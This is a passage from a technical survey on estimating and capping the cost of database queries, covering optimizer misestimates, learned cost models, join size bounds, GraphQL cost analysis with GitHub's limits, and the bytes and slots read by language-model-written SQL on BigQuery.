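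The 2025 paper also describes the benchmark's limitations. An undergraduate wrote the queries by hand, and it does not claim that they represent real workloads. JOB has no subqueries, outer joins or GROUP BY clauses, all of which are common in practice. The original results on how thoroughly an optimizer should search join orders were wrong because of a data-handling mistake. Leis, Radke and colleagues corrected the mistake in a journal version, *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass*. The correction did not concern the estimation errors described above.

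The direction of the errors depends on the queries, so an operator cannot correct the estimates by multiplying them all by a fixed safety factor. Optimizers predict too few rows on JOB as the number of joins grows, but too many on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark whose queries come from language models. An agent's queries may well resemble SQLStorm more than JOB.

### Learned cost models

Because the standard assumptions are often false, many researchers have tried machine learning instead. They train a cost model on past queries and their measured running times, and it predicts how many seconds a new query will take rather than a cost in arbitrary units. In published tests, these learned models usually have a lower median q-error than PostgreSQL.

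Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?*, asked whether smaller errors in cost estimates lead to better query plans. They trained seven published learned cost models on thousands of queries per database, from a collection of 20 real databases. They compared these models with PostgreSQL's own cost estimates, converted to seconds with a fitted straight line. For each of 70 simplified JOB queries, they generated every possible join order and selected the one each model predicted to be fastest.

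All seven models beat PostgreSQL on median q-error for the film data. None beat it at picking join orders:

| Who picks the join order | Total running time for 70 queries |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 446 s |
| PostgreSQL 10 | 518 s |
| Best learned model (Zero-Shot) | 530 s |
| Worst learned model (QueryFormer) | 830 s |

The learned models did better on a different task, choosing the method for a single join. One of them, DACE, picked the fastest method for 82% of the queries on the film data, compared with 60% for PostgreSQL 10. But PostgreSQL's choices had the lowest total running time there, because the total depends less on how often a model is wrong than on how much time each mistake adds. DACE also takes PostgreSQL's cost estimate as an input, and when the researchers removed it, DACE's score fell from 82% to 44%.

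Heinrich and colleagues trace the problem to the largest errors. Developers train these models to be accurate for the typical query, and their estimates for other queries can be far too high or far too low. The training data contributes to these errors because it comes from plans that an ordinary optimizer has already selected, so bad plans are rare. Researchers also stop training queries that run too long, after 30 seconds in this experiment, so the data omits the slowest plans. This is a serious gap for a validator, which most needs to recognise these bad and slow plans.

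One of the seven models, MSCN, takes the query text and samples of the tables as input, but not the plan. It predicted the same running time for every join order of a query, even when the slowest took five times as long as the fastest. A validator that predicts running time from SQL text alone has the same limitation, because running time depends on the plan.

There is less evidence from production systems. According to *Still Asking*, Microsoft ran a system that learned which optimizer settings made particular queries faster, and reported limited gains. Performance measurements were noisy and took substantial resources to collect. Companies are also cautious because users rarely notice when a query gets faster but quickly complain when one gets slower, so a method that improves average performance can still be unacceptable. By 2025, learned methods were not widely used in industry.

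### Choosing a plan and rejecting a query

An optimizer chooses between plans, so it only needs to rank them roughly correctly. If its estimates for two plans are both a hundred times too low, it still picks the faster one. Choosing the slower of two plans that take nearly the same time adds almost no running time. This is why databases work well most of the time with estimates that are often wrong by a factor of ten.

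To reject dangerous queries, a validator compares each query's estimated cost with a fixed limit, so the estimate itself must be accurate. It must be accurate even for the rare expensive queries, where estimates are worst, and a low median error is weak evidence of accuracy on those queries.

Take the shop's server again, with a rule that rejects any query whose predicted time is over five seconds:

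| Query | Predicted | Actual | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and customers with no join condition | 10 s | 10 s | rejected, correctly |
| Harmless report, overestimated a hundredfold | 50 s | 0.5 s | rejected, wrongly |
| Several related filters, underestimated a thousandfold | 0.4 s | 400 s | approved, wrongly |

The rule catches the query with the missing join condition, but no threshold handles all three queries correctly. The operator would have to set the threshold below 0.4 seconds to stop the third query, and that would reject many more harmless queries. Admitting the second would require a threshold above 50 seconds, which would also let the first through.

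Suppose the operator wants no query to run longer than *L* seconds, and the q-error is guaranteed never to exceed *q*. A query's actual time is at most *q* times its estimate, so the operator can enforce the limit by rejecting queries with estimates above a threshold of *L*/*q* seconds. But an estimate can also be *q* times too high, so this rule may reject any query that takes more than *L*/*q*² seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds and a maximum q-error of 10, the threshold is 10 seconds and the rule may reject queries that take just over one second. With a maximum q-error of 1,000, it may reject queries that take just over a tenth of a millisecond. The usual estimators, however, have no guaranteed maximum q-error.

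The JOB experiments show both kinds of mistake. Some queries run with PostgreSQL's own estimates finished in about a millisecond despite very high predicted costs, and a threshold would have rejected them. Most of the queries that never finished had nested-loop joins, which PostgreSQL chose because it predicted very few rows. A threshold might well have approved those queries.

The second pattern arises partly because an optimizer picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which favors plans whose costs it underestimates. IBM's researchers saw this when they fed the true row counts from finished queries back into their optimizer. Plans it had already tried now had realistic, higher predicted costs, so it switched to untried plans whose costs it still underestimated, which the researchers called "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance".

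Estimates can also change when a query is reworded without changing its meaning. Leis and colleagues swapped the order of the tables and conditions in a simple query with two joins, and PostgreSQL predicted 3, 9, 128 or 310 rows, depending on the wording. The true number was 2,600. An agent whose query fails a cost check will often rewrite it and try again, and the new version may pass although it does the same work.

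An operator who sets a threshold in PostgreSQL's cost units also has to find out what those units mean in seconds on a particular machine, and PostgreSQL's documentation says there is "no well-defined method" for setting the weights used to calculate them. Some services instead forecast a quantity that is easier to predict. Google's BigQuery, for example, forecasts the number of bytes a query will read.

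### Guaranteed limits on the size of a join

An upper bound prevents wrong approvals as long as its assumptions hold. For a join of two tables, the simplest bound is the product of their row counts. A tighter one uses the maximum degree, which is the number of times the most common value occurs in the join column. If no customer has placed more than 50 orders, joining 10,000 customers to their orders gives at most 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 rows, however unevenly the orders are spread. The usual estimate has the same form but uses the average number of orders per customer, so it can be too low.

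Some queries join tables in a loop. Suppose a social network has a table of 10,000 rows, each recording that one account follows another. A query for all triangles, in which A follows B, B follows C and C follows A, joins three copies of this table. Multiplying all three row counts gives a limit of 10,000³, or a trillion, rows in the result. Any two of the copies already determine all three accounts, so 10,000², or 100 million, is also a valid limit.

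The true maximum is far lower. Each triangle corresponds to a point in a cube whose three axes stand for A, B and C. The first copy of the table lists the permitted pairs of A and B, so it limits the shadow that the points cast on one wall of the cube. The other two copies limit the shadows on two more walls. If the table has *N* rows, each shadow has an area of at most *N*, and a solid with three such shadows has a volume of at most *N* to the power of 1.5. The volume is the number of triangles, so 10,000 rows can produce at most 1,000,000. Some data reaches this limit. If 100 accounts all follow one another and themselves, the table has 10,000 rows and all 100 × 100 × 100 combinations count as triangles.

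This is an example of the AGM bound, named after Atserias, Grohe and Marx. In general, each table gets a weight, chosen so that the weights of the tables containing any given column add up to at least 1. The result has at most as many rows as the product of the table sizes, each raised to the power of its table's weight. In the triangle query, every column appears in two tables, so a weight of one half for each table is enough, and the bound is √(*N* × *N* × *N*).

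Despite this, databases have not adopted the AGM bound. Most ordinary queries join tables in a chain or a star, without loops. When a query joins two tables, each usually has columns that the other lacks, so both need a weight of 1. The bound is then the product of the row counts, which is far too high for the shop's correct query.

Recent methods get tighter bounds from more detailed statistics. Abo Khamis and Olteanu (2023), in *Join Size Bounds using Lp-Norms on Degree Sequences*, use the whole list of degrees rather than just the highest. For the triangle query, one of their formulas reduces to the sum of the squared degrees, where an account's degree is the number of accounts it follows. Suppose one account follows 500 others and 950 accounts follow 10 each, which again makes 10,000 rows:

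| What the bound uses | Maximum number of triangles |
|---|---|
| Row counts of two copies | 100,000,000 |
| Row count and highest degree (10,000 × 500) | 5,000,000 |
| Row counts of all three copies (AGM) | 1,000,000 |
| Squared degrees (500² + 950 × 10²) | 345,000 |

Each line is a valid upper limit, so a database can compute them all and keep the lowest. The actual number of triangles may still be zero.

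Zhang, Mayer and colleagues (2025) built a system on this idea, called *LpBound*, and tested it on versions of JOB and other benchmarks. It needed only a few megabytes of statistics and computed a bound in under half a millisecond on average. One test used 400 queries that searched for looping patterns in a network of scientific co-authors. PostgreSQL predicted one row for every query, which was too low by seven to eight orders of magnitude, so a validator with a limit on predicted rows would have approved them all. Another database, DuckDB, predicted more rows as the patterns grew, eventually overestimating by more than twelve orders of magnitude, while LpBound came closest to the true row counts.

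On queries without loops, the bounds become looser as the number of tables grows, just as ordinary estimates become too low. One refinement in LpBound, which applies a filter on one table to the tables joined to it, made the bounds about five times tighter in the median case and over ten times tighter in the worst. Zhang and colleagues report that their bounds can be orders of magnitude more accurate than ordinary databases' estimates, whereas *Still Asking* reports that practical rules of thumb are often closer to the truth than worst-case bounds. Both can be true because ordinary estimates can be close for many queries and badly wrong for a few, while a bound is usually somewhat too high and never too low.

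This kind of error is better for a validator, which can safely approve a query whose bound is under the limit. If the bound is over the limit, the query may still be harmless, and the operator has to decide whether to reject it or run it with a time limit. Overestimates can cause more trouble in query planning. Abo Khamis and colleagues note that when researchers replaced PostgreSQL's estimates with upper bounds, queries that needed a lot of computation tended to run faster because the optimizer became more cautious, but queries that needed little tended to slow down.

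LpBound's guarantee holds only while the data matches the stored statistics, so a bound computed from last night's may be too low if many rows have been added since. It also does not handle subqueries, and it covers only joins on equal values. An agent may well write a query that LpBound does not support, and then there is no bound to check.

A bound on the final result also does not limit the intermediate work, because most databases join two tables at a time. Suppose half of the 10,000 rows in the network record accounts that follow one celebrity, and the other half record accounts that the celebrity follows. Joining the first two copies of the table then produces at least 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million two-step paths, even if hardly any of them close into a triangle. Newer algorithms join all the tables at once and keep both the running time and the result within the AGM bound. Some databases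 now include these algorithms, but they need extra data structures built first, which can make them slower than ordinary joins on queries without loops like the triangle. The optimizer therefore has to predict which method will be faster, and its row estimates are least reliable for queries with loops.

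## GraphQL: computing a limit from the shape of a query

The tighter join bounds depend on statistics about the data, and those can go out of date. An upper bound is easier to find in GraphQL, a query language that allows less than SQL does. Facebook released it as open source in 2015, and companies such as GitHub let outside programs use it to request data. If the service sets a maximum length for every list it returns, a validator can work out the largest possible response from the query's text and a description of the service, without looking at the data.

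### Lists inside lists

A GraphQL service has a schema that defines types of objects and the fields of each type. GitHub's types include repositories (software projects), issues (bug reports and requests) and comments. Some fields hold a plain value, such as a name, while others lead to further objects, so a client can nest one request inside another. The server fetches each field's value from a database or another service using a function called a resolver.

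This query asks for a user's repositories, the issues in each one and the comments on each issue:

```graphql
{ viewer {
    repositories(first: 100) { nodes {
      name
      issues(first: 50) { nodes {
        title
        comments(first: 10) { nodes { bodyText } }
      } }
    } }
} }
```

The `first` arguments cap the lists, so the response can contain at most 100 repositories, 100 × 50 = 5,000 issues and 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 comments, for a total of 55,100 objects. This maximum is the same however many repositories the user has.

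Each additional level of lists multiplies the total. In many schemas, a client can add levels indefinitely because the types refer to each other in a loop. For example, a user has friends, who are also users with friends. The response can then grow exponentially with the length of the query. *An Empirical Study of GraphQL Schemas* (Wittern, Cha and colleagues, 2019) found that such growth was possible in 14 of 16 commercial schemas and 3,219 of 8,399 schemas from open-source projects.

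A GraphQL query can return a huge result from a small database. *Lightweight summary of our paper "Semantics and Complexity of GraphQL"* (Hartig, 2018) gives an example from Hartig's work with Jorge Pérez. In a database of three people, Alice knows the other two, and both of them know Alice. A query that asks whom Alice knows, and whom they know, returns Alice's name twice. Every two further levels double the number of copies, so 20 levels return 1,024 copies and 60 levels return about a billion. XML entities expand in much the same way.

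Hartig and Pérez also tried nested queries on GitHub's public service. They asked for the owners of some repositories, then for those owners' repositories, and so on, with up to five repositories at each step. Colyer reports in *Semantics and complexity of GraphQL* that the queries with six and seven levels timed out after about ten seconds. GitHub's nesting limit at the time was 25 levels. Depth is a poor measure of how much a query returns. Four nested lists of 100 objects each can produce 100 million objects at the lowest level, while a query with ten levels and no lists returns very little.

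Hartig and Pérez proposed calculating the exact size of the response before producing it. Their algorithm calculates the size of each part of the query's result at each object, and stores the answer in case the same combination comes up again. For Alice and 60 levels, it does fewer than 200 small calculations instead of producing a billion copies. The running time grows with the size of the query multiplied by the size of the data.

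The drawback is that the algorithm has to consult the data. A GraphQL server may assemble responses from several databases and outside services, and asking all of them for list lengths can itself use a lot of resources. A validator that sits in front of the server may have no access to them.

### What the service's owner declares

Cha, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis*, calculate a limit without consulting the data. Their method requires the service's owner to add some information to the schema:

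- which arguments cap the length of a list, such as `first`
- the default limit for each list, meaning the most objects it can return when the client gives no such argument
- a weight for each type of object and each resolver, to reflect that some cost more than others

A validator then works through the query from the inside out and calculates two figures. One is the size of the response, measured in objects. The other is the number of times the server will have to call a resolver, which is closer to the server's own work. With every weight set to 1, and leaving out plain values and wrappers such as `nodes`, the rules for a list are:

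objects = list limit × (1 + objects requested inside each item)

resolver calls = 1 + list limit × (calls needed inside each item)

For the query above, the first rule gives 100 × (1 + 50 × (1 + 10)) = 55,100 objects. The second gives 1 + 100 × (1 + 50 × 1) = 5,101 calls: one for the list of repositories, 100 for the lists of issues and 5,000 for the lists of comments.

Cha and colleagues prove that neither figure can be lower than the true one, for any query and any data. If a limit holds for the request inside each item of a list, and the list has at most 50 items, then 50 times that limit holds for the whole list. The proof repeats this step at every level of nesting, up to the top of the query.

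The proof assumes that the server never returns a list longer than the limit the client gave, or longer than the default limit if the client gave none. A structural check cannot confirm this. While setting up their tests, the researchers found that two fields on Yelp, the business review site, ignored the limit argument and returned lists of other lengths. Yelp's engineers confirmed that this was a bug.

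The default limits are just as important. *GraphQL Cost Directives* (Matsa and Wittern, 2021), a draft standard for writing these declarations into a schema, explains that the analysis has to treat a list as infinite if its length isn't declared. The resulting bound is correct but useless. In 2019, Wittern and colleagues found no commercial schema that put a limit argument on every field returning a list.

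Adding a default limit can change what existing clients receive. In May 2025 Instructure, which makes the teaching platform Canvas, introduced a default page size of 20 for results that were previously unlimited. Instructure's *GraphQL API change log* lists this among the changes that cause no error but may result in fewer values than expected, so a program that does not request the next page could miss data.

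### The test on GitHub and Yelp

Cha and colleagues generated random queries and collected 5,000 responses from each of the two services between April 2019 and March 2020. Configuring the analysis took 50 lines for GitHub, whose schema has 22,071 lines, and 39 for Yelp. The calculated figure was never below the true one. How far above it was varied a good deal:

| Share of queries | GitHub, objects | GitHub, resolver calls | Yelp, objects | Yelp, resolver calls |
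|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound exactly right | 8.4% | 54.7% | 21.8% | 60.1% |
| Less than 25% too high | 60.3% | 84.9% | 26.1% | 63.0% |
| Less than 50% too high | 84.0% | 92.2% | 30.1% | 66.7% |

The analysis took a median of 3 milliseconds per query on a 2017 laptop, and its running time grows linearly with the query's length.

The researchers ran three open-source tools on the same GitHub queries. One could not read limit arguments, so they configured it to assume 100 objects for every paginated list. Its median overestimate was 634%, compared with 19% for the new method. The other two tools counted a list without a limit argument as a single object. About 64% of their predictions were too low, so an operator could not have relied on either tool for an upper limit.

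GitHub's own check had the same weakness. It mishandled unpaginated lists and accepted a query from the researchers that could grow exponentially. The server ran the query until it timed out. GitHub fixed the check after the researchers reported the problem.

To avoid overloading the two services, Cha and colleagues did not send any query with a calculated figure above 1,000. The proof covers larger queries, but the percentages in the table do not show how loose the bound is for them. It is probably looser, because few users have data that fills every list at every level. If the user in the example has 100 repositories with five issues each and two comments on each issue, the response contains 100 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,600 objects, and the bound of 55,100 is about 34 times that number.

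An operator who rejects queries based on their bound will therefore reject some that would have used little computation. The server software described in ChilliCream's *Cost Analysis* has a default limit of 10,000 on a similar count of objects, so it would reject the example query even for a user with no repositories. The client can get the same data in smaller pages, but this takes more requests.

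### A closer estimate without the guarantee

In *Learning GraphQL Query Costs* (2021), Mavroudeas, Baudart and colleagues, who include most of the people behind the 2020 method, tried to reduce the overestimates with machine learning. They collected over 100,000 responses from GitHub and 30,000 from Yelp and trained a model to predict the size of each response. The model's inputs included the fields named in the query, the shape of the query's parse tree and the upper bound from the earlier method.

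| | Average response | Average error of the upper bound | Average error of the learned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 79 | 31.5 | 8.2 |
| Yelp | 1,301 | 14,180.5 | 60.7 |

On Yelp the bound was off by about eleven times the size of an average response, and the learned estimate by about 5%. But the learned estimate can be too low, just as a database's estimate can. The researchers simulated a gateway that accepted queries by predicted size. When the limit was tight, up to 6% of the GitHub queries exceeded it, by as much as 80%. On Yelp up to 15% exceeded it, some by more than double. Violations became rarer as the limit rose.

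These errors can be acceptable when charging customers or enforcing an hourly allowance, because the total is what matters. In the simulations, the errors largely cancelled out, so the total stayed within budget. That doesn't help when a limit has to protect a server from a single enormous query.

Mavroudeas and colleagues also simulated an attacker's query that looks small but returns a huge result. They took ordinary queries and raised only the upper bound among the model's inputs. The prediction barely moved at first, then rose steeply and finally levelled off, because this type of model does not extrapolate well beyond its training data. The researchers consider this reasonably robust, since a very large bound did produce a large prediction. However, they did not run real hostile queries, and the flat stretch at the start means the model could moderately underestimate some results. The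 model also needs retraining as the service's data changes, whereas the upper bound does not, provided that the declared limits still hold.

Matsa and Wittern suggest that an operator use the upper bound to refuse unsafe queries and a count taken during execution to bill for the queries it runs. In their small example, a query for up to five users has a bound of 11 units but uses 7 when only three users exist. The server would decide whether to run the query based on the 11 units, then bill for 7.

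### GitHub's current limits

GitHub now combines a bound calculated in advance with several limits that apply later. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* lists these for an ordinary user:

| What GitHub limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Length of each paginated list | the client must request between 1 and 100 items |
| Objects ("nodes") in one query | 500,000 |
| Points per hour | 5,000 |
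| Requests at the same time | 100, shared with GitHub's other main interface |
| Processor time for GraphQL | 60 seconds per minute |
| Time to process one request | 10 seconds |

GitHub checks the first two before it runs the query. The example query passes, with 55,100 nodes. If the client raised the number of comments per issue from 10 to 98, the total would be 495,100 and the query would still pass. At 99, the total would be 500,100, and GitHub would reject the query even if none of the issues had comments.

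GitHub calculates points from the number of requests needed to fill every list, not the number of objects. It divides the total by 100 and rounds, with a minimum of one point. The example needs 5,101 requests, the same as the number of resolver calls above, so it uses 51 points. Asking for 98 comments per issue instead of 10 still uses 51 points, because the server fetches the same number of lists. The response can be up to nine times larger, however, so GitHub also needs the node limit.

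When a company runs GitHub on its own servers, the rate limits are off until an administrator sets them, but the node limit still applies.

### The work behind a field

The number of objects is a good measure of a server's work only if each object takes about the same amount of work. Hartig and Pérez proved that a server can produce a response in time proportional to its size, but they assumed that it can look up each neighbouring object in constant time. In practice, a resolver might read one stored value, search millions of documents or wait for another company's server. A field that returns a project's total number of comments can also take a lot of work, like the shop's query for a row count.

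Weights are meant to correct for this. In one of Matsa and Wittern's examples, a list of top products counts as 5 units, or 20 if the client adds a filter, because filtering makes the resolver work harder. But the owner has to choose these numbers, and the proof guarantees only that the weighted total will not be too low. If a resolver with a weight of 1 sometimes takes a minute, the bound still holds but is a poor guide to running time. Cha and colleagues gave every object and list the same weight in their tests, so the results do not show how well weights predict running time. *Enhancing GraphQL Security by Detecting Malicious Queries Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model chooses the weights from the schema, which saves the owner effort but still does not measure the work.

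GraphQL requests can also create, change or delete data, and the calculated response size doesn't include how much data they change. A request that deletes a large project and returns a one-word confirmation would have a tiny calculated size. GitHub has a separate limit for creating content, generally 80 requests a minute and 500 an hour.

GitHub's recent changes suggest that counting nodes in advance was not enough. In July 2025, GitHub began to count timed-out requests towards the hourly allowance (*Including timeouts in primary rate limits*, 2025). Two months later it added a cap on the resources a single query can use while it runs, and a query over the cap returns partial results and an error (*GraphQL API resource limits*, 2025). A client can calculate in advance whether its query will pass the node limit, but it can't predict whether the server will finish the query, because GitHub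 keeps the cap's exact thresholds secret.

### Repeated requests

The bound covers only one query, and pagination leads clients to send many. To fetch all the issues in a project with 10,000, a program must make at least 100 requests, each well within the limits. An account with an hourly allowance of 5,000 points can run the example query 98 times an hour, retrieving up to 5.4 million objects. The allowance applies to each account separately, so it doesn't limit the total across GitHub's many accounts.

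Requests can together exceed a server's capacity even when each one is within its limits. On August 17, 2026, an outage of nearly eight hours affected GitHub's website, login system and programming interfaces in general. Fedorov (2026), in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, attributed it to demand that had outgrown critical components. Commits, or saved changes to code, had risen from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion.

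## SQL written by language models: valid, read-only and expensive

A GraphQL validator can calculate the largest possible response because the service caps the length of its lists. SQL has no such caps, yet many companies let language models write it so that employees can query a database in plain English. The models have become good at this. BIRD is a benchmark of English questions with reference answers in SQL. According to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, frontier models score in the mid-80s on BIRD, and a model the company trained for the task matched the human score of about 93% on a corrected version. But a correct query can still use a lot of computing resources, and the usual checks do little to prevent that.

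### One query and four checks

Suppose an agent wants to see what a table contains before it writes its real query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM post_history;
```

The table records every edit to Stack Overflow posts. Google hosts a public copy on BigQuery, its cloud data warehouse, where the table has 152 million rows and takes up 113 gigabytes.

The parser accepts the query because it is a single valid SELECT statement. Rejecting malformed SQL would have saved little money, since BigQuery does not charge for queries that return an error. The database then checks the agent's role. A read-only role can't change the table, but it can read all of it.

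This one table holds about half of the dataset's 230 gigabytes, so an operator who leaves it off the list of permitted tables roughly halves the data that an agent can read in one pass. The agent can then no longer answer any questions about edits, even small ones, so the operator might offer a smaller summary table instead.

Finally, the host may add `LIMIT 100` to any query that has no row limit. This keeps the result small, which saves memory on the host and tokens in the model's next input. It can also mislead the agent, which may add up 100 orders and report the total as if it covered every order in the table.

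The limit does not make this query cheaper on BigQuery, which stores each column separately and charges for all the data in the columns a query selects. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, a row limit on an ordinary table changes only how many rows come back. The agent would pay for 113 gigabytes to look at 100 rows. Clustered tables are an exception. BigQuery groups their rows into blocks by the values in chosen columns, and it can stop once it has read enough blocks.

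PostgreSQL would handle the same query well, since it can stop reading after 100 rows. But if the agent asked for the 100 longest edits, PostgreSQL would have to examine every row to find them, unless it had a suitable index. Similarly, a query for the ten users with the most questions has to count everyone's questions before it can return ten rows. A validator that adds a limit therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the work.

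Agents often look at sample rows like this. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, tested a typical agent whose tool for fetching table definitions can also fetch a few rows with a `SELECT *` statement. They ran it on Spark, but the same query could be expensive on BigQuery. Google Cloud advises customers not to explore tables with queries and offers a free preview instead.

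The agent in that experiment also had a checking tool, which used the language model to review each query's syntax before the query ran. On eight questions from BIRD, this step took between 42% and 72% of the total time, depending on the model. It was the slowest step for every model, and it did not check how much data the query would read.

### Measured costs on BigQuery

In *Cost-Aware Text-to-SQL*, Deochake and Mukhopadhyay (2025) measured what model-written queries cost on the Stack Overflow data. They wrote 30 questions, ranging from simple counts to joins of four or more tables, and gave them to six models along with the table definitions. The prompt did not mention cost. They ran the 180 queries with BigQuery's result cache switched off. Five models answered every question correctly, and GPT-5.1 got one wrong.

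| Model | Mean data read per query | Median | Queries over 5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 1,789 MB | 1,370 MB | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,039 MB | 1,625 MB | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 2,191 MB | 1,270 MB | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (reasoning) | 2,440 MB | 1,300 MB | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3,496 MB | 1,190 MB | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6,037 MB | 1,365 MB | 4 |

The medians are close together, but the highest mean is 3.4 times the lowest because a few queries read far more than the rest. GPT-5.1 wrote the largest when asked for questions posted by users with a reputation above 100,000. That query read 36.6 gigabytes, nearly the size of the questions table. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay attribute such outliers partly to selecting unnecessary columns. In one query that joined questions with users, GPT-5.1 selected every column, including the full text of each post.

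The most common fault was a missing date filter. BigQuery can divide a table into partitions by date, and a query that filters on the date reads only the partitions it needs. The models left out a useful filter in 26 of 108 cases. BigQuery's optimizer can't add the missing filter, because nothing in the query shows that the user wanted only one year. Two queries also contained an unintended cross join, like the shop's query with no join condition. Both still returned the right answer because a later step removed the extra rows, so anyone who tested only the answers would have missed the problem.

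The three models with extended reasoning read 44.5% less data on average than the other three. This is limited evidence that reasoning helps, because the two groups' medians differ by only 6%, each model wrote only one query per question, and the reasoning models were also their companies' flagship products. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay suggest that reasoning helps a model remember filters, and report that the reasoning models applied them in 89% of applicable queries, compared with 67% for the others. However, their table of faults shows 13 missing filters out of 54 in both groups. All six models have successors, so their ranking matters less now than the pattern of a few very large queries among many ordinary ones.

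Running time was a poor guide to the bill. Its correlation with the amount of data read was 0.16, so it explained less than 3% of the variation. BigQuery spreads a large scan over many machines, so a query can read a whole table in seconds. The length of the SQL was an even poorer guide, with a correlation of 0.05. A short `SELECT *` can read far more data than a long query that names its columns and filters them.

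### What efficiency benchmarks measure

BIRD has scored efficiency as well as correctness from the start. Its original measure, the Valid Efficiency Score, gave a wrong query zero. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, a correct query scored the square root of the reference query's running time divided by its own:

score = √(reference time ÷ generated time)

BIRD (2024) dropped this measure because the ratio had no upper limit. Suppose a model writes ten correct queries, nine of which take four times as long as the reference and one of which is 100 times faster. The nine score 0.5 each and the other scores 10, for an average of 1.45. The model appears to write faster SQL than the reference, although most of its queries are much slower.

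A newer measure, R-VES, limits the credit for speed. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) gives a version in which a correct query earns 1 point if it is faster than the reference query and two thirds of a point if it takes twice as long. One system, *R³-SQL* (2026), answered 75.03% of BIRD's development questions correctly and scored 69.73 on R-VES. The small gap suggests that most of its correct queries ran about as fast as the reference queries.

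That is somewhat reassuring, but only for small databases. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* lists 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes, an average of about 350 megabytes each. Stack Overflow's edit history alone is more than 300 times that average. A needless scan may take a moment on a BIRD database, but in a warehouse it can take minutes or cost real money. BIRD's reference queries are also unreliable. Thinking Machines rechecked a smaller BIRD evaluation set and found errors in 52.8% of the items.

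A ratio also hides the effect of growing data, because the reference query slows down too. Eizaguirre and colleagues ran a standard business query on the same cluster with 100 times more data, and it took 13.3 times as long. The original BIRD score barely altered the comparison between models across such changes in scale. Eizaguirre and colleagues argue for measuring the expected cost of a valid answer. If one attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, an agent that retries until it succeeds spends *C*/*p* on average. At 20 cents per attempt and a success rate of two thirds, that is 30 cents. The formula applies only if somebody notices the wrong answers, and a query that returns the wrong number of rows without an error may go unnoticed.

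A model asked to speed up its own query may break it. In *Diff-SQL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,100 slow queries, each with a faster version that experts had checked, and asked models to rewrite the slow ones. On average, 22.7% of the rewrites failed to run or returned different results, and the rate reached 43% for the worst model, Kimi-K2-Thinking. Failures became less common when the models edited only the slow part and then checked the edit in a separate step, but a small model trained to do this still broke 28.7% of the queries. The most direct way to catch a broken rewrite is to run the original query and compare the results, which uses the resources that the rewrite was supposed to save.

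### BigQuery's dry run and byte cap

An operator can also find out the price of a query before running it. BigQuery offers a dry run, which checks the query and reports how many bytes it will process, "assuming the tables are not modified". For an ordinary table this figure should be exact, because BigQuery charges for the full size of the selected columns, which it knows in advance. It does not have to predict how many rows will pass a filter or match in a join, which PostgreSQL can misestimate by a factor of a thousand.

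For clustered tables, the estimate is an upper bound. If a query filters on the columns the table is clustered by, BigQuery can skip blocks with no matching rows, and the bill may be lower.

A separate setting, maximum bytes billed, limits the bytes a query can be billed for. BigQuery estimates the bytes just before it runs the query, and if the estimate is over the limit, the query fails without charge. The estimate is either exact or too high, so a query whose estimate is under the limit should not exceed it when it runs. However, BigQuery may reject a query on a clustered table that would have stayed under the limit.

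Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* lists a rate of 6.25 dollars per tebibyte (2⁴⁰ bytes, or about 1.1 trillion), after a free tebibyte each month. At that rate, GPT-5.1's largest query costs:

36,640,000,000 ÷ 1,099,511,627,776 × $6.25 ≈ $0.21

Deochake and Mukhopadhyay divided bytes by an even trillion, so their dollar figures are about 10% too high. At the official rate, all 180 queries together cost about three dollars, which the free allowance would have covered. The total is small because the dataset is small for a data warehouse. If the tables were a thousand times larger, the same SQL text would cost 208 dollars each time it ran.

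A cap of 5 gigabytes would have stopped ten of the 180 queries, at least nine of which returned correct answers. An agent whose query is rejected can often try again with fewer columns or a date filter, but some questions require a large scan. A very low cap can block even queries on small tables, because BigQuery bills at least 10 mebibytes for each table a query uses. In Google Cloud's example, a limit of one million bytes blocks a query on a small table of words from Shakespeare.

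The estimate also leaves out computing work. The shop's query with no join condition would get a slightly lower estimate than the correct query because it reads fewer columns, even though it forms 100 million row pairs. BigQuery measures computing capacity in slots, each roughly equivalent to one processor. In Deochake and Mukhopadhyay's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a four-table join that used 46,620 slot-seconds, or about 13 slot-hours, while its other 29 queries averaged 72.

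Customers who pay by bytes are not billed for those slots, but their other queries may have to wait, since all the queries in a project generally share about 2,000 slots. Customers can also pay for slots instead of bytes. At the 6 cents per slot-hour that Google Cloud lists for its Enterprise edition, that single join would cost about 78 cents, while all 30 of Sonnet's queries together would cost 35 cents if billed by bytes. Some functions that a query can call, such as custom Python code, also incur charges for processor and memory use that a byte count does not reflect.

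### Statement timeouts

A statement timeout limits running time directly. PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` setting, which is off by default, makes the server cancel any statement that runs longer than a chosen time. It works even when the optimizer has badly misjudged the query, which is when a cost threshold is weakest. But PostgreSQL lets an ordinary session change its own timeout, so either the validator must block such changes or a separate process must cancel queries that run too long.

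When the server cancels a query for reaching a hard limit, the work it has already done is wasted because the agent gets no result. The byte cap avoids this waste by rejecting a query before it starts.

Google Cloud warns that cancelling a running BigQuery query can cost as much as letting it finish. Many expensive queries also finish before a timeout would stop them. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay set a limit of 300 seconds, but the average query took under five seconds with every model, including GPT-5.1.

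Sonnet's large join also finished in time. All 30 of its queries together took about 131 seconds, so the join must have used more than 350 slots at once on average. When a system can spread a query over hundreds of processors, a time limit bounds the computing work only if the operator also limits the number of processors:

maximum slot-seconds = maximum slots × time limit

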